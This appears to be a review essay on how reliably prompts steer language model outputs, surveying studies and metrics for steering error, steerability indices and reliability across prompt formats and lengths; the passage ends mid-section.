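# How reliably language model outputs can be steered when the format and length of the prompt change

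## What it means to steer a language model with a prompt

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. They usually control a trained model through its prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies before the model answers. Steerability is how closely a model's outputs match the range of things its users may ask of it. *STEER-BENCH* (2025), a test built from the norms of Reddit communities, similarly defines it as a model's ability to adapt its outputs to the guidance, preferences, norms or constraints that users and developers provide.

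People can write the same request as a list or a sentence, place it before or after a long document, or add it to a page of other rules. Steering a model is difficult because these choices may change its output even when the user wants the same thing.

### From prompt to output

Before a language model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Layout can affect the output because line breaks, asterisks and capital letters enter the calculation in the same way as words. Since each chosen token becomes input for the next step, one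 different token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

Decoding is the step of picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. When sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Anthropic warns that identical inputs to its service may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Comparing two layouts therefore requires knowing how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

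The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 1,047,576 for GPT-4.1. Instructions, documents, images, descriptions of software tools and earlier turns all take up room in the window. Because each message and answer stays there and becomes input to the next turn, as Anthropic's *Context windows* describes, a user who types one short line late in a conversation may be sending a very long prompt.

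Most chat systems divide the prompt into a system prompt, where the application's developer sets the general behaviour, and a user turn, written by the person using the application. OpenAI gives instructions in the system or developer role precedence over those in the user role. A chat template joins all the messages into a single token sequence, with separators to mark who is speaking, as the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) explains for one family of models. The model has to learn from training what the separators mean and which instructions should take precedence.

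A prompt may also contain few-shot examples, which are sample cases of the task with the desired answers. GPT-3 depended heavily on them. Afridi and colleagues describe a later shift in use from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want." But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of an answer.

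Instruction tuning made the change possible. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token of a document. If it is asked for a summary at this point, it may well continue with a second request, because its training text includes lists of requests. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks stated in ordinary language, paired with good responses. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts two early results. FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was instruction-tuned on more than 60 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not trained on. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had only 1.3 billion parameters, but people preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

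These results measure task success and human preference. They do not show that control had become consistent, and there is evidence that it had not. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to the prompt largely unchanged. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive to rewording, misspelling and changes of format than the untuned models they came from.

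### One request and four ways to change it

Take a user who wants a summary of a report, under 100 words long and formal in style. The request might arrive as plain text:

```
Task: summarise the attached report
Length: under 100 words
Style: formal
```

It might use markdown, a notation that marks bullets, bold type and headings with symbols:

```
- **Task:** summarise the attached report
- **Length:** under 100 words
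- **Style:** formal
```

A developer who keeps requests in a spreadsheet might send a table row under its headings:

```
| Task | Length | Style |
|---|---|---|
| summarise the attached report | under 100 words | formal |
```

And most people would simply write prose:

```
Please summarise the attached report in under 100 words and in a formal style.
```

The plain text, the markdown and the table contain the same words and differ only in layout. Prompt format refers to such differences in separators, casing, or the choice of markdown, table or prose, with the content unchanged. The prose sentence also adds a "please" and some connecting words, so it changes the wording as well as the format. Wording is a separate variable, but turning a list into a paragraph nearly always changes it a little. A prompt version is one of several prompts that ask for the same thing but differ in layout, wording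 or both.

Published sets of prompt versions often change several things at once. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) has five versions of a set of three rules (no commas, at least 300 words, at least three titled sections). One version is a run of sentences, another is a numbered list, and a third puts "DO NOT" and "MUST" in capitals. Four of the five open with a line about what kind of assistant the model is. If a model obeyed one version and not another, nobody could tell from that alone whether the numbering, the capitals or the opening line was responsible.

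The prose request is a little over twenty tokens at Anthropic's rate, and attaching a 30,000-word report would add about 50,000. This would increase prompt length, the number of tokens the model reads before it answers, about two-thousandfold without changing the request. Testing the effect of length alone takes some care, because a longer report is also harder to summarise. One solution is to add text that is irrelevant to the task. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, call this neutral padding and compare it with added text that is relevant to the model's decision.

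A prompt's layout also affects its length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same invented facts in four layouts and counted the tokens. Compared with plain text, prose took 22% more tokens, markdown 26% more and a table 37% more. The difference is trivial for a short request, but for a document that nearly fills the context window, changing the layout also changes the length substantially.

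Finally, leave the report as it is and put the request among other rules:

```
Please summarise the attached report in under 100 words and in a formal style.
Use British spelling.
Do not use exclamation marks.
Begin with the word "This".
[27 more rules]
```

Thirty short rules might add only 600 tokens, very few compared with the report, but they increase the number of constraints the model must satisfy from two to thirty-two. Instruction load is the number of instructions the model must follow at once. Kutomanov stresses that rules differ in difficulty and can interfere with each other, so a prompt with more rules may be harder for reasons other than their number. For example, a 100-word summary is harder to write if it must include fifteen given names.

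### The format of the prompt and the format of the answer

"Format" can mean the layout of the prompt or the layout the prompt requests for the answer, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a prompt can be written in markdown, or it can ask for an answer in markdown. The request is an instruction, so whether the model follows it is a question of steerability like any other. An ideal model would give the same answer however the prompt is laid out, but should change its answer exactly as the user asks.

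Anthropic advises developers that the style of a prompt may influence the style of the response, and that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce the markdown in the output. A user who writes a prompt in markdown can therefore get bullet points without asking for them.

Requests about the form of an answer are convenient for researchers because a program can often check whether the answer follows them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark IFEval on such verifiable instructions in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions from 25 types, including word limits, required keywords, a set number of bullet points, answers entirely in lower case and answers in JSON, a structured data format. The team also rephrased the prompts, since a model might otherwise score well by handling one phrasing of an instruction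 well.

Under strict scoring, GPT-4, the stronger of the two models in that 2023 test, followed 83.57% of the individual instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. A strict check would fail a response that ended with the required phrase but put it in bold, so Zhou and colleagues added a loose score, which checks the response again after removing markdown emphasis, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. On the loose score, GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 79.30% of the prompts. The loose check can wrongly pass a response, for instance when cutting the first line brings an overlong answer under its word limit.

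In the example request, "under 100 words" is verifiable and "formal" is not, at least not directly. Researchers can ask people to judge formality, but this is slow and expensive. They can also use a formula, as *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) did when it scored formality from the mix of parts of speech in a text. A third option is a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini as the judge for constraints that code cannot verify.

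Judge models also make errors, which can be large. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten IFEval instructions at once. A judge model estimated the share of fully compliant answers at 0.657, while a program put it at 0.213. The program's figure is the one to trust because a program could check those instructions, but no such correction is available for a quality like formality.

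Chang and colleagues give two reasons why a high score for following instructions is not the same as steerability. First, many benchmarks draw on common requests, so they barely test rare combinations. Users seldom ask for text that is more formal but shorter, which is roughly what the example asks for, though they often ask for text that is more formal and longer. Second, a single score can hide side effects, which are changes in attributes the user did not ask to change. A summary could meet the word limit and sound properly formal but be much harder to read than the user wanted, and IFEval would not detect this.

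### Capability, steerability and robustness

A model may return the wrong output because it lacks the capability to produce the right one, or because the prompt did not elicit an output the model could have produced. Steerability concerns the second kind of failure.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested whether people can get a model to produce something it is known to be able to produce. They showed participants an image that a text-to-image model had generated and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it. Participants had five attempts each, and the study covered ten models. Separate annotators rated the reproductions as unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A smaller study with language models gave similar results.

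Vafa and colleagues measure steering against the best output that the model can produce, so a model with only one possible output counts as perfectly steerable, even though it would do terribly against the whole range of things that users may ask for. They acknowledge this oddity and recommend measuring what a model can produce as well as how well people can steer it.

Robustness is a different property. It means that the result stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. A model that ignored every instruction and always printed the same paragraph would be perfectly robust but useless. Less extreme cases are a problem for measurement. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model giving generic, template-like answers to moral questions would pass a test of invariance while showing no sensitivity to the questions. *BeliefScope*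 (2026) similarly observes that a model can look stable under irrelevant pressure because it also fails to take in relevant information.

*Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, included prompts meant to help and prompts meant to hinder. A model that followed all of them faithfully would show large swings in accuracy, so a high standard deviation across those prompts could be a sign that the model follows prompts well rather than a fault.

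Ideally, a model's output changes when the request or the relevant facts change, but stays the same when only the presentation changes. Greiche and colleagues call this selective robustness, and they tested for it with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model played a hospital manager who could transfer emergency supplies to another hospital or keep them. In one version, a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each had its own local arrangement. The researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They wrote every scenario in four ways (prose, alternative prose, bullets and a table) and measured the probability that the model would choose to transfer.

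Some prompts that explained little or nothing about how the arrangement applied to the decision produced fairly stable choices, but the models barely responded to the difference between the two worlds. Those prompts would have scored well on a test that measured only robustness. When the prompt spelled out how the arrangement applied, both models responded strongly to the difference. Sol's choices also became more stable across the four presentations, but Terra's did not. In one local scenario, Terra chose to transfer with a probability of 89.9% under the alternative prose and at most 0.9% under the other three presentations.

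This was a pilot with one scenario and two models from the same family. No independent raters checked that the four presentations meant the same thing, so the alternative prose may have contained a hint that the others lacked. The pilot also measured a choice between two actions, which is quite different from measuring how closely the text a user receives matches the one requested. But unlike most tests of prompt format, it included a change that should alter the output as well as changes that should not.

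## Steerability as distance from the request and as shift from the default

To compare models, researchers have to measure how closely outputs match requests. They can place the request and the output in the same space and measure the distance between them, or they can measure how far a prompt moves a model from its default behaviour. These measures can disagree, because a model that shifts a long way in the requested direction may go well past the point the user wanted.

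### Distance from the request

To measure the gap, Chang and colleagues describe every text by four numbers, each computed with a formula: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. They rescale each attribute so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts. This scale runs from a US school grade of 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty, and from 78 to 1,509 words for length.

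A rewriting task then has three points: the source text *s*, the request *r* (where the user wants the text to end up) and the output *o*. The steering error is the straight-line distance from *r* to *o*. It can be large because the model went the wrong distance or because it changed something else along the way, so Chang and colleagues split it into a part that lies along the line from *s* to *r* and a part at right angles to that line:

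```
steering error = distance from r to o
miscalibration = (part of the error along the line s–r) / (distance from s to r)
orthogonality  = (part of the error at right angles to it) / (distance from s to o)
```

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, as a fraction of the change requested. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a fraction of the change the model actually made.

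Suppose the first coordinate is reading difficulty and the second is formality. A user has a text at (0.3, 0.4), roughly sixth-grade reading, and wants it at (0.7, 0.4), roughly tenth-grade reading with the same formality. The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). The output is 0.1 too low on reading difficulty and 0.3 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The user asked for a 0.4 increase in reading difficulty, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 on both axes, a total distance of about 0.42. The user didn't ask for the 0.3 increase in formality, so the orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

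Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. Here the angle is 45 degrees. Orthogonality depends only on direction, so a rewrite that barely changed the text would still score 1 if that change were at a right angle to the request. A model that returned the source text unchanged would count as having no side effects, although its miscalibration would be 1 and its steering error 0.4.

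The main test uses 64 source texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, with 32 requests for each, or 2,048 in total. Each request changes three of the four attributes, chosen at random. The prompt uses "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Before scoring, Chang and colleagues sort the requests and the outputs into the same coarse bins, so that a model does not lose points for failing to guess exactly how much "slightly" means.

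Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452. Picking the level of every attribute at random would give 0.770, so the model followed the requests, but loosely. GPT-4.1 did a little better at 0.429. Without a human baseline, it is hard to say how much of the remaining error a good editor could avoid.

Larger models came closer to the right distance. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. But side effects stayed large in every family tested, including Llama, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Among the Llama models, Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality, at 0.718, which means at least half of its rewrites deviated from the requested direction by about 46 degrees or more.

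Many of these side effects follow familiar correlations. Text that is harder to read is often more formal, and when the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B only for harder text, the result tended to be more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Attributes are already correlated in the source texts, which might explain part of this, but Llama-3.1-8B also seems to add correlations of its own. Chang and colleagues fitted a regression to its rewrites and removed what the source and the request could account for, and many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign to those in the source texts. They call this small check on one model preliminary.

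The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the accuracy of its formulas. When a judge model compared rewrites with their sources, its judgment of the direction of change matched the formula's in 84% of cases for length, but in only 73% for reading difficulty and formality and 67% for vocabulary. For example, when asked to make a news story about a singer much more informal, the model wrote long, rambling sentences full of "like" and "totally". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. The measure counts this increase as a side effect, though I doubt many readers would struggle with the rewrite.

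The measure also covers only the four attributes, so a rewrite that got the singer's name wrong could still have a steering error of zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Chang and colleagues did not vary the formatting of the prompt, so their figures show how far outputs are from requests, but not whether laying out the same request differently would change the outputs.

### Better prompts, more attempts and retraining

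Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, starting with changes to the prompt. Some versions asked the model to plan its edits first, some gave specific editing instructions, and some forbade any change beyond the one requested. Dropping the prohibition and adding specific instructions cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The prohibition reduced side effects somewhat, but they remained severe under every prompt.

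Best-of-N sampling worked better. The model writes N answers to the same request, and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study, including GPT-4.1, reached with one. So the small model could produce closer rewrites but rarely did on the first try. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs an automatic way to pick the best answer. The four formulas provide one, but there is no such formula for a request to make a text funnier.

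The last remedy was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Chang and colleagues used steering error as the penalty. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change one at a time. The table gives mean scores on 1,024 requests about texts not in the training set. These scores are not comparable with the four-attribute results above.

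| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, and a single attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the original. The gain came from moving the text the right distance, while mean orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's prose gives 0.121 after training, but its table lists that figure for best-of-128.) The original model's score is low partly because it returned the source text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases, which the trained model no longer did. Training against side effects alone nearly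 eliminated them, but the model then missed the requested change by more than the full size of that change on average.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes at once. Before training, requests that ran against the usual correlation produced more side effects, measured as orthogonality, than requests that ran with it, by 0.114. Afterwards the difference was 0.005, which they read as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap closed mostly because orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that ran with the correlation. On requests that ran against it, orthogonality barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

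### Shift from the default

Measuring distance from the request requires a numerical target. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by measuring how far a prompt can shift a model from its usual behaviour. The study covered 32 traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. The system prompt told the model that it abides by certain principles and then listed *k* statements expressing the trait or its opposite, for example "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The researchers then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, yes or no.

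The answers give a profile, which is an estimate of how likely the model is to respond in line with the trait. The steerability index compares the default profile with the steered one:

```
index = (distance from default to extreme − distance from steered to extreme)
        / (distance between the two extremes)
```

The extremes are the profiles of a model that always answers in line with the trait and of one that never does. Distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In a simplified example, a model that gives agreeable answers 70% of the time by default and 85% of the time after steering has moved 0.15 of the full range, so its index is 0.15. Its index could not have exceeded 0.30, because 70% of its answers were already agreeable by default.

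A low index can therefore mean that a model is hard to steer or that it was already close to the extreme. Phi-3-mini was already almost entirely at one end of the openness scale before any steering. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B moved on average by 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite-7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limits on steering to both skewed defaults and a difference in how easily models move in each direction.

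Adding statements generally moved the models further, so here a longer prompt meant more control. The more advanced models moved further and levelled off sooner, perhaps because they needed fewer statements to identify the requested behaviour. The trend did not always hold, and Phi-3-medium in particular sometimes moved less as the list grew. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, might make a model less responsive to a long list of statements.

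The extra statements add information as well as tokens, and some evidence suggests that the information, rather than the added length, accounts for their effect. *STEER-BENCH* tests whether 13 models can answer multiple-choice questions as members of a given Reddit community would, using 30 pairs of contrasting communities such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. In one condition the prompt contained twelve sample answers on unrelated topics, and in another it contained twelve of the community's answers on the topic of the question. Nearly all the models did better with the on-topic examples. Two Claude models did best with only the community's name and no examples, which suggests that they had already learned a good deal about these forums in training.

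The best models in *STEER-BENCH* reached about 65% accuracy, against a reported 81% for human experts. GPT-4o wrote the answer key from samples of each community's comments, so a model that resembles GPT-4o may have an advantage. The body of the paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.815 between people and the answer key. If the 81% is this kappa, then raw human accuracy was higher than 81% and the models are further behind.

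The main limitation of Miehling and colleagues' index as a measure of steerability is that it has no target. Someone who wants a slightly more agreeable assistant does not want the most agreeable one possible, yet the index keeps rising up to the extreme. It also covers one trait at a time, so it cannot show when a prompt for conscientiousness makes the model less friendly. A model's yes or no to a statement also may not predict how it writes. The researchers looked at some free-form answers, which shifted in the expected direction, but they acknowledge that the match is hard to quantify.

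### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

Both approaches leave open whether a better prompt would have worked. Vafa and colleagues address this by splitting a user's disappointment into two parts:

```
best possible result − result obtained
  = (best possible result − best result the model can produce)      producibility gap
  + (best result the model can produce − result obtained)           steerability gap
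```

The producibility gap and the steerability gap are both measured on the user's own scale of satisfaction. Better training data might close the producibility gap, while closing the steerability gap may require a better interface. In the image-reproduction study, the model had generated the target images itself, so the producibility gap is zero and any remaining shortfall is a failure of steering.

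Some of that shortfall comes from the model's handling of the prompt. For 54% of first attempts, raters thought the user's prompt described the target image better than it described the image the model made from it. Users also learned less from their attempts than their progress suggests. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o each user's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the target or any of the results. These blind variations achieved 52% of the users' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 variations.

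Their smaller experiment on text used five language models and 118 news headlines that a model had rewritten in a particular style. Participants saw both versions of a headline and tried to prompt the same model to produce the restyled one without using its words. Raters were very satisfied with only 18% of the results. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

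The ban on using the target's words makes this harder than ordinary prompting, where users can say exactly what they want. Applying the framework to language models also raises a theoretical problem, because a model that samples its tokens has some tiny probability of producing almost any text. It is therefore more useful to measure how often a good answer appears than whether one is possible. Chang and colleagues' best-of-N results are more direct evidence of this, since they show how much closer to the request the best of 4 or 128 attempts comes than a single attempt.

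### Finer requests and newer models

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests whether control weakens across three levels of increasingly specific requests. For the trait of autonomy, level 1 asks the model to express autonomy, level 2 to do so by presenting decisions as its own, and level 3 to include the term "self-authored". Other requests concern sentiment and features of language such as redundancy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it showed the requested quality, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low.

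Control weakened sharply at the finer levels, but mainly for activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs to change its behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, the three activation methods averaged 1.67, 2.76 and 2.94 at level 1 but 0.05, 0.07 and 1.72 at level 3. Prompting stayed at around 3 throughout, but when the prompt contained no examples, sentiment scores were about 0.4 lower at level 3 than at level 2 in all three models tested. Llama-3.1-8B also fell from 3.14 to 2.10 on language features, though three examples in the prompt brought it back to 3.15. These are small models from 2024, and each request covered a single quality. A judge model is also an odd choice at level 3, where a program could check whether the word is there.

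Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on mathematics in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to solve competition problems with full written proofs, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts that asked for a particular style. They compared correct proofs in pairs and turned the results into chess-style ratings. The win rate in the table, calculated from the median rating change, estimates how often a model's steered proof would beat its own default proof when judged in the requested direction.

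| Style requested | Median rating change | Implied win rate | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter (mild prompt) | +634 | 83% | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Shorter (strong prompt) | +1,114 | 94% | −10.9 | 31.7 |
| Less computation | +250 | 65% | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| More computation | −181 | 61% | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Easier to follow | +66 | 54% | −1.8 | 14.7 |
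| Harder to follow | −262 | 66% | −1.1 | 11.8 |

Nearly every model's proofs shifted in the requested direction under every prompt, but the size of the shift varied widely. Asking for brevity had a large effect, while asking for an easier proof did little, perhaps because the default proofs were already about as simple as the models could make them. Like Miehling and colleagues' index, these ratings measure the shift from the default rather than the distance to a target, so they show that the models can write shorter proofs on request but not whether they can hit a particular length.

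The loss of accuracy is a side effect in the sense used here, because no one requested it. Petrov and colleagues found that models told to be brief often skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The mild prompt achieved 57% of the strong prompt's rating gain with half the loss of accuracy, so it is usually the better choice.

The models' default styles also persisted under steering. When all the models received the same style prompt, their ranking stayed close to the default ranking for five of the six prompts, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. The correlation was 0.57 for the prompt requesting harder proofs, where the models had started out close together. By default, Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were about 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. A developer who wants short proofs can ask any of these models for them, but will probably do better by also choosing one that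 is concise by default.

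## Measures of reliability across versions of a prompt

A model with a low steering error under one prompt may have a higher one when the user lays out the same request differently. To test reliability, researchers give a model the same items under several versions of a prompt and record the scores in a table, with a row for each item and a column for each version. Most of the measures below summarise such a table for questions with right and wrong answers, so they describe the reliability of accuracy rather than of steerability.

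### Comparing average scores

Let A(v) be the model's accuracy under version v, which is the average of one column. Three common measures use only these averages:

```
spread              = highest A(v) − lowest A(v)
standard deviation  = square root of the average of (A(v) − mean A)²
worst-version score = lowest A(v)
```

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced spread along with FormatSpread, a method that samples formats differing in separators, casing and spacing. Spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding versions can raise it but never lower it. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task in their main analysis, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. A spread over ten versions is therefore not comparable with one over a hundred.

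The standard deviation takes every version into account. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calculated it over 12 templates per benchmark. However, a rare collapse and a common, moderate loss can produce the same standard deviation. Suppose one model scores 80% under nine versions and 30% under the tenth, while another scores 80% under five versions and 50% under the other five. Both have a standard deviation of 15 points, but their spreads are 50 and 30 points.

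The worst-version score matters most to a developer who cannot control how users write. But it reflects ability as well as reliability, so a model that always scores 40% does worse than one that ranges from 45% to 90%.

Other measures concern the comparison between models. Hua and colleagues rank K models under each version and compute Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of versions:

```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (K × (K² − 1))
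```

They then average the correlations over all the pairs. A value of 1 means that the order of the models never changes, which is useful to someone choosing a model. But the value would still be 1 if one format lowered every model's score by 20 points. The measure is coarse when there are few models. If two adjacent models swap places, the correlation falls to 0.80 among four models but only to 0.96 among seven. The measure also counts such a swap the same whether the two scores are nearly equal or far apart. Sclar and colleagues avoid this by counting how often one model leads another by at least a given margin under one format and trails it by at least that margin under another.

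### When a steady average hides changing answers

Suppose two models answer four questions in four formats, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
              Model A               Model B
              F1  F2  F3  F4        F1  F2  F3  F4
Question 1     1   1   1   1         1   0   1   0
Question 2     1   1   1   1         1   0   0   1
Question 3     0   0   0   0         0   1   1   0
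Question 4     0   0   0   0         0   1   0   1
Accuracy      .5  .5  .5  .5        .5  .5  .5  .5
```

Both models have an accuracy of 0.5 in every format, so their spread and standard deviation are 0 and their worst-version score is 0.5. Rank correlation can't distinguish them either, since they tie in every format. Yet reformatting a question never changes whether model A gets it right, while switching between two randomly chosen formats changes model B's result two times out of three. These changes cancel out in each column, so no measure based on column averages can detect them.

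The all-versions score does detect them. It is the share of questions that a model gets right under every version, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. It can never exceed the worst-version score, because a question answered correctly under every version is also answered correctly under the worst one. Like spread, it depends on the number of versions, since each extra version is another chance to fail. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) mentions a similar measure, pass^k, which *τ*-bench uses to evaluate AI agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task.

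Hua and colleagues report a related measure called perfect agreement, the share of questions for which all versions of the prompt give the same result, right or wrong. Model A scores 100% and model B scores 0%. A model that got every question wrong would also score 100%, so perfect agreement needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of the whole table into two parts. If p is the share of versions under which a question is answered correctly, then:

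```
item difficulty  = variance of p across questions
prompt version   = average of p × (1 − p) across questions
brittleness share = prompt version / (item difficulty + prompt version)
```

For model A, p is 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance of p across questions is 0.25 and p × (1 − p) is 0 on every question, so the brittleness share is 0. For model B, p is 0.5 on every question. Item difficulty therefore contributes nothing and the prompt version contributes 0.25, so the brittleness share is 1.

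| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation over versions | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-version score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-versions score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Brittleness share | 0 | 1 |

The brittleness share can mislead because it is a fraction of the total variance, which also differs across models and benchmarks. If a strong model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of the prompt versions, its brittleness share is about 51%. If a weaker model always gets 50 right and 48 wrong, and its answers to the other two change in the same way, its share is about 2%. The same number of answers change in both cases, but the strong model has almost no other variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains high shares on benchmarks that current models have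 nearly mastered. I would therefore want to see the variance due to prompt version as well as the share.

Questions that a model always gets wrong cause a different problem, because they count as perfectly stable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, therefore also measures the variance over only the examples that the model solves under at least one version of the prompt. This removes the credit for consistent failure, but two models may then be scored on different sets of examples.

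Sadrieh also shows how much a comparison of averages can miss. The global span is the spread defined above. The local span is the gap between the best and worst versions for each example, averaged over the examples. The global span can never exceed the local span, because it uses the same best and worst versions for every example, while the local span can use different ones for each.

```
interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span
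```

For model B the global span is 0 and the local span is 1, so the interaction fraction is 1. Across 11 datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the mean interaction fraction was 54%, so more than half of the variation within examples did not show up in the averages. The exception was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Its fraction was 15% because a few templates did badly on nearly all of its examples. The local span is calculated from the extremes for every example, so small fluctuations also inflate it.

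### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

Counting right answers does not work for open-ended requests, and it cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that does not use correctness at all. They take the answer that the model gives to one version and ask how likely the model would have been to give that same answer under another version. If y_j is the answer to version x_j, the index for one request is:

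```
average over all pairs of different versions i, j of
   | ln P(y_j given x_i) − ln P(y_j given x_j) |  /  (number of tokens in y_j)
```

POSIX is the average of this index over all requests in a dataset. An index of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means switching versions typically changes the probability of an answer by a factor of two per token. For a ten-token answer, this is a factor of about a thousand.

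The index tends to rise when the versions produce a larger number of different answers, when those answers are more evenly distributed, and when they differ more in meaning. It also rises when the model gives the same answer every time but with varying confidence, which may be an early sign of instability that measuring accuracy would not detect.

The index's main drawback is that a model that is confidently and consistently wrong gets an excellent score. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two answers with the same meaning but different wording can also raise the index. This difference would not matter to a user who only needs a correct summary. Calculating the index also requires the probability of a given text under a given prompt, which companies often do not provide for their models.

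### Separating the prompt from chance

So far each cell in the table has held a single answer. But a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and if researchers run each prompt only once, they can mistake this variation for sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

If a model answered true-or-false questions by tossing a fair coin, whatever the format, its brittleness share would be about 75% with four formats and one run of each, and would approach 100% with more formats. The spread would also be misleading. On 100 questions, the model's accuracy would have a standard error of 5 points, so the best of ten formats would beat the worst by about 15 points on average.

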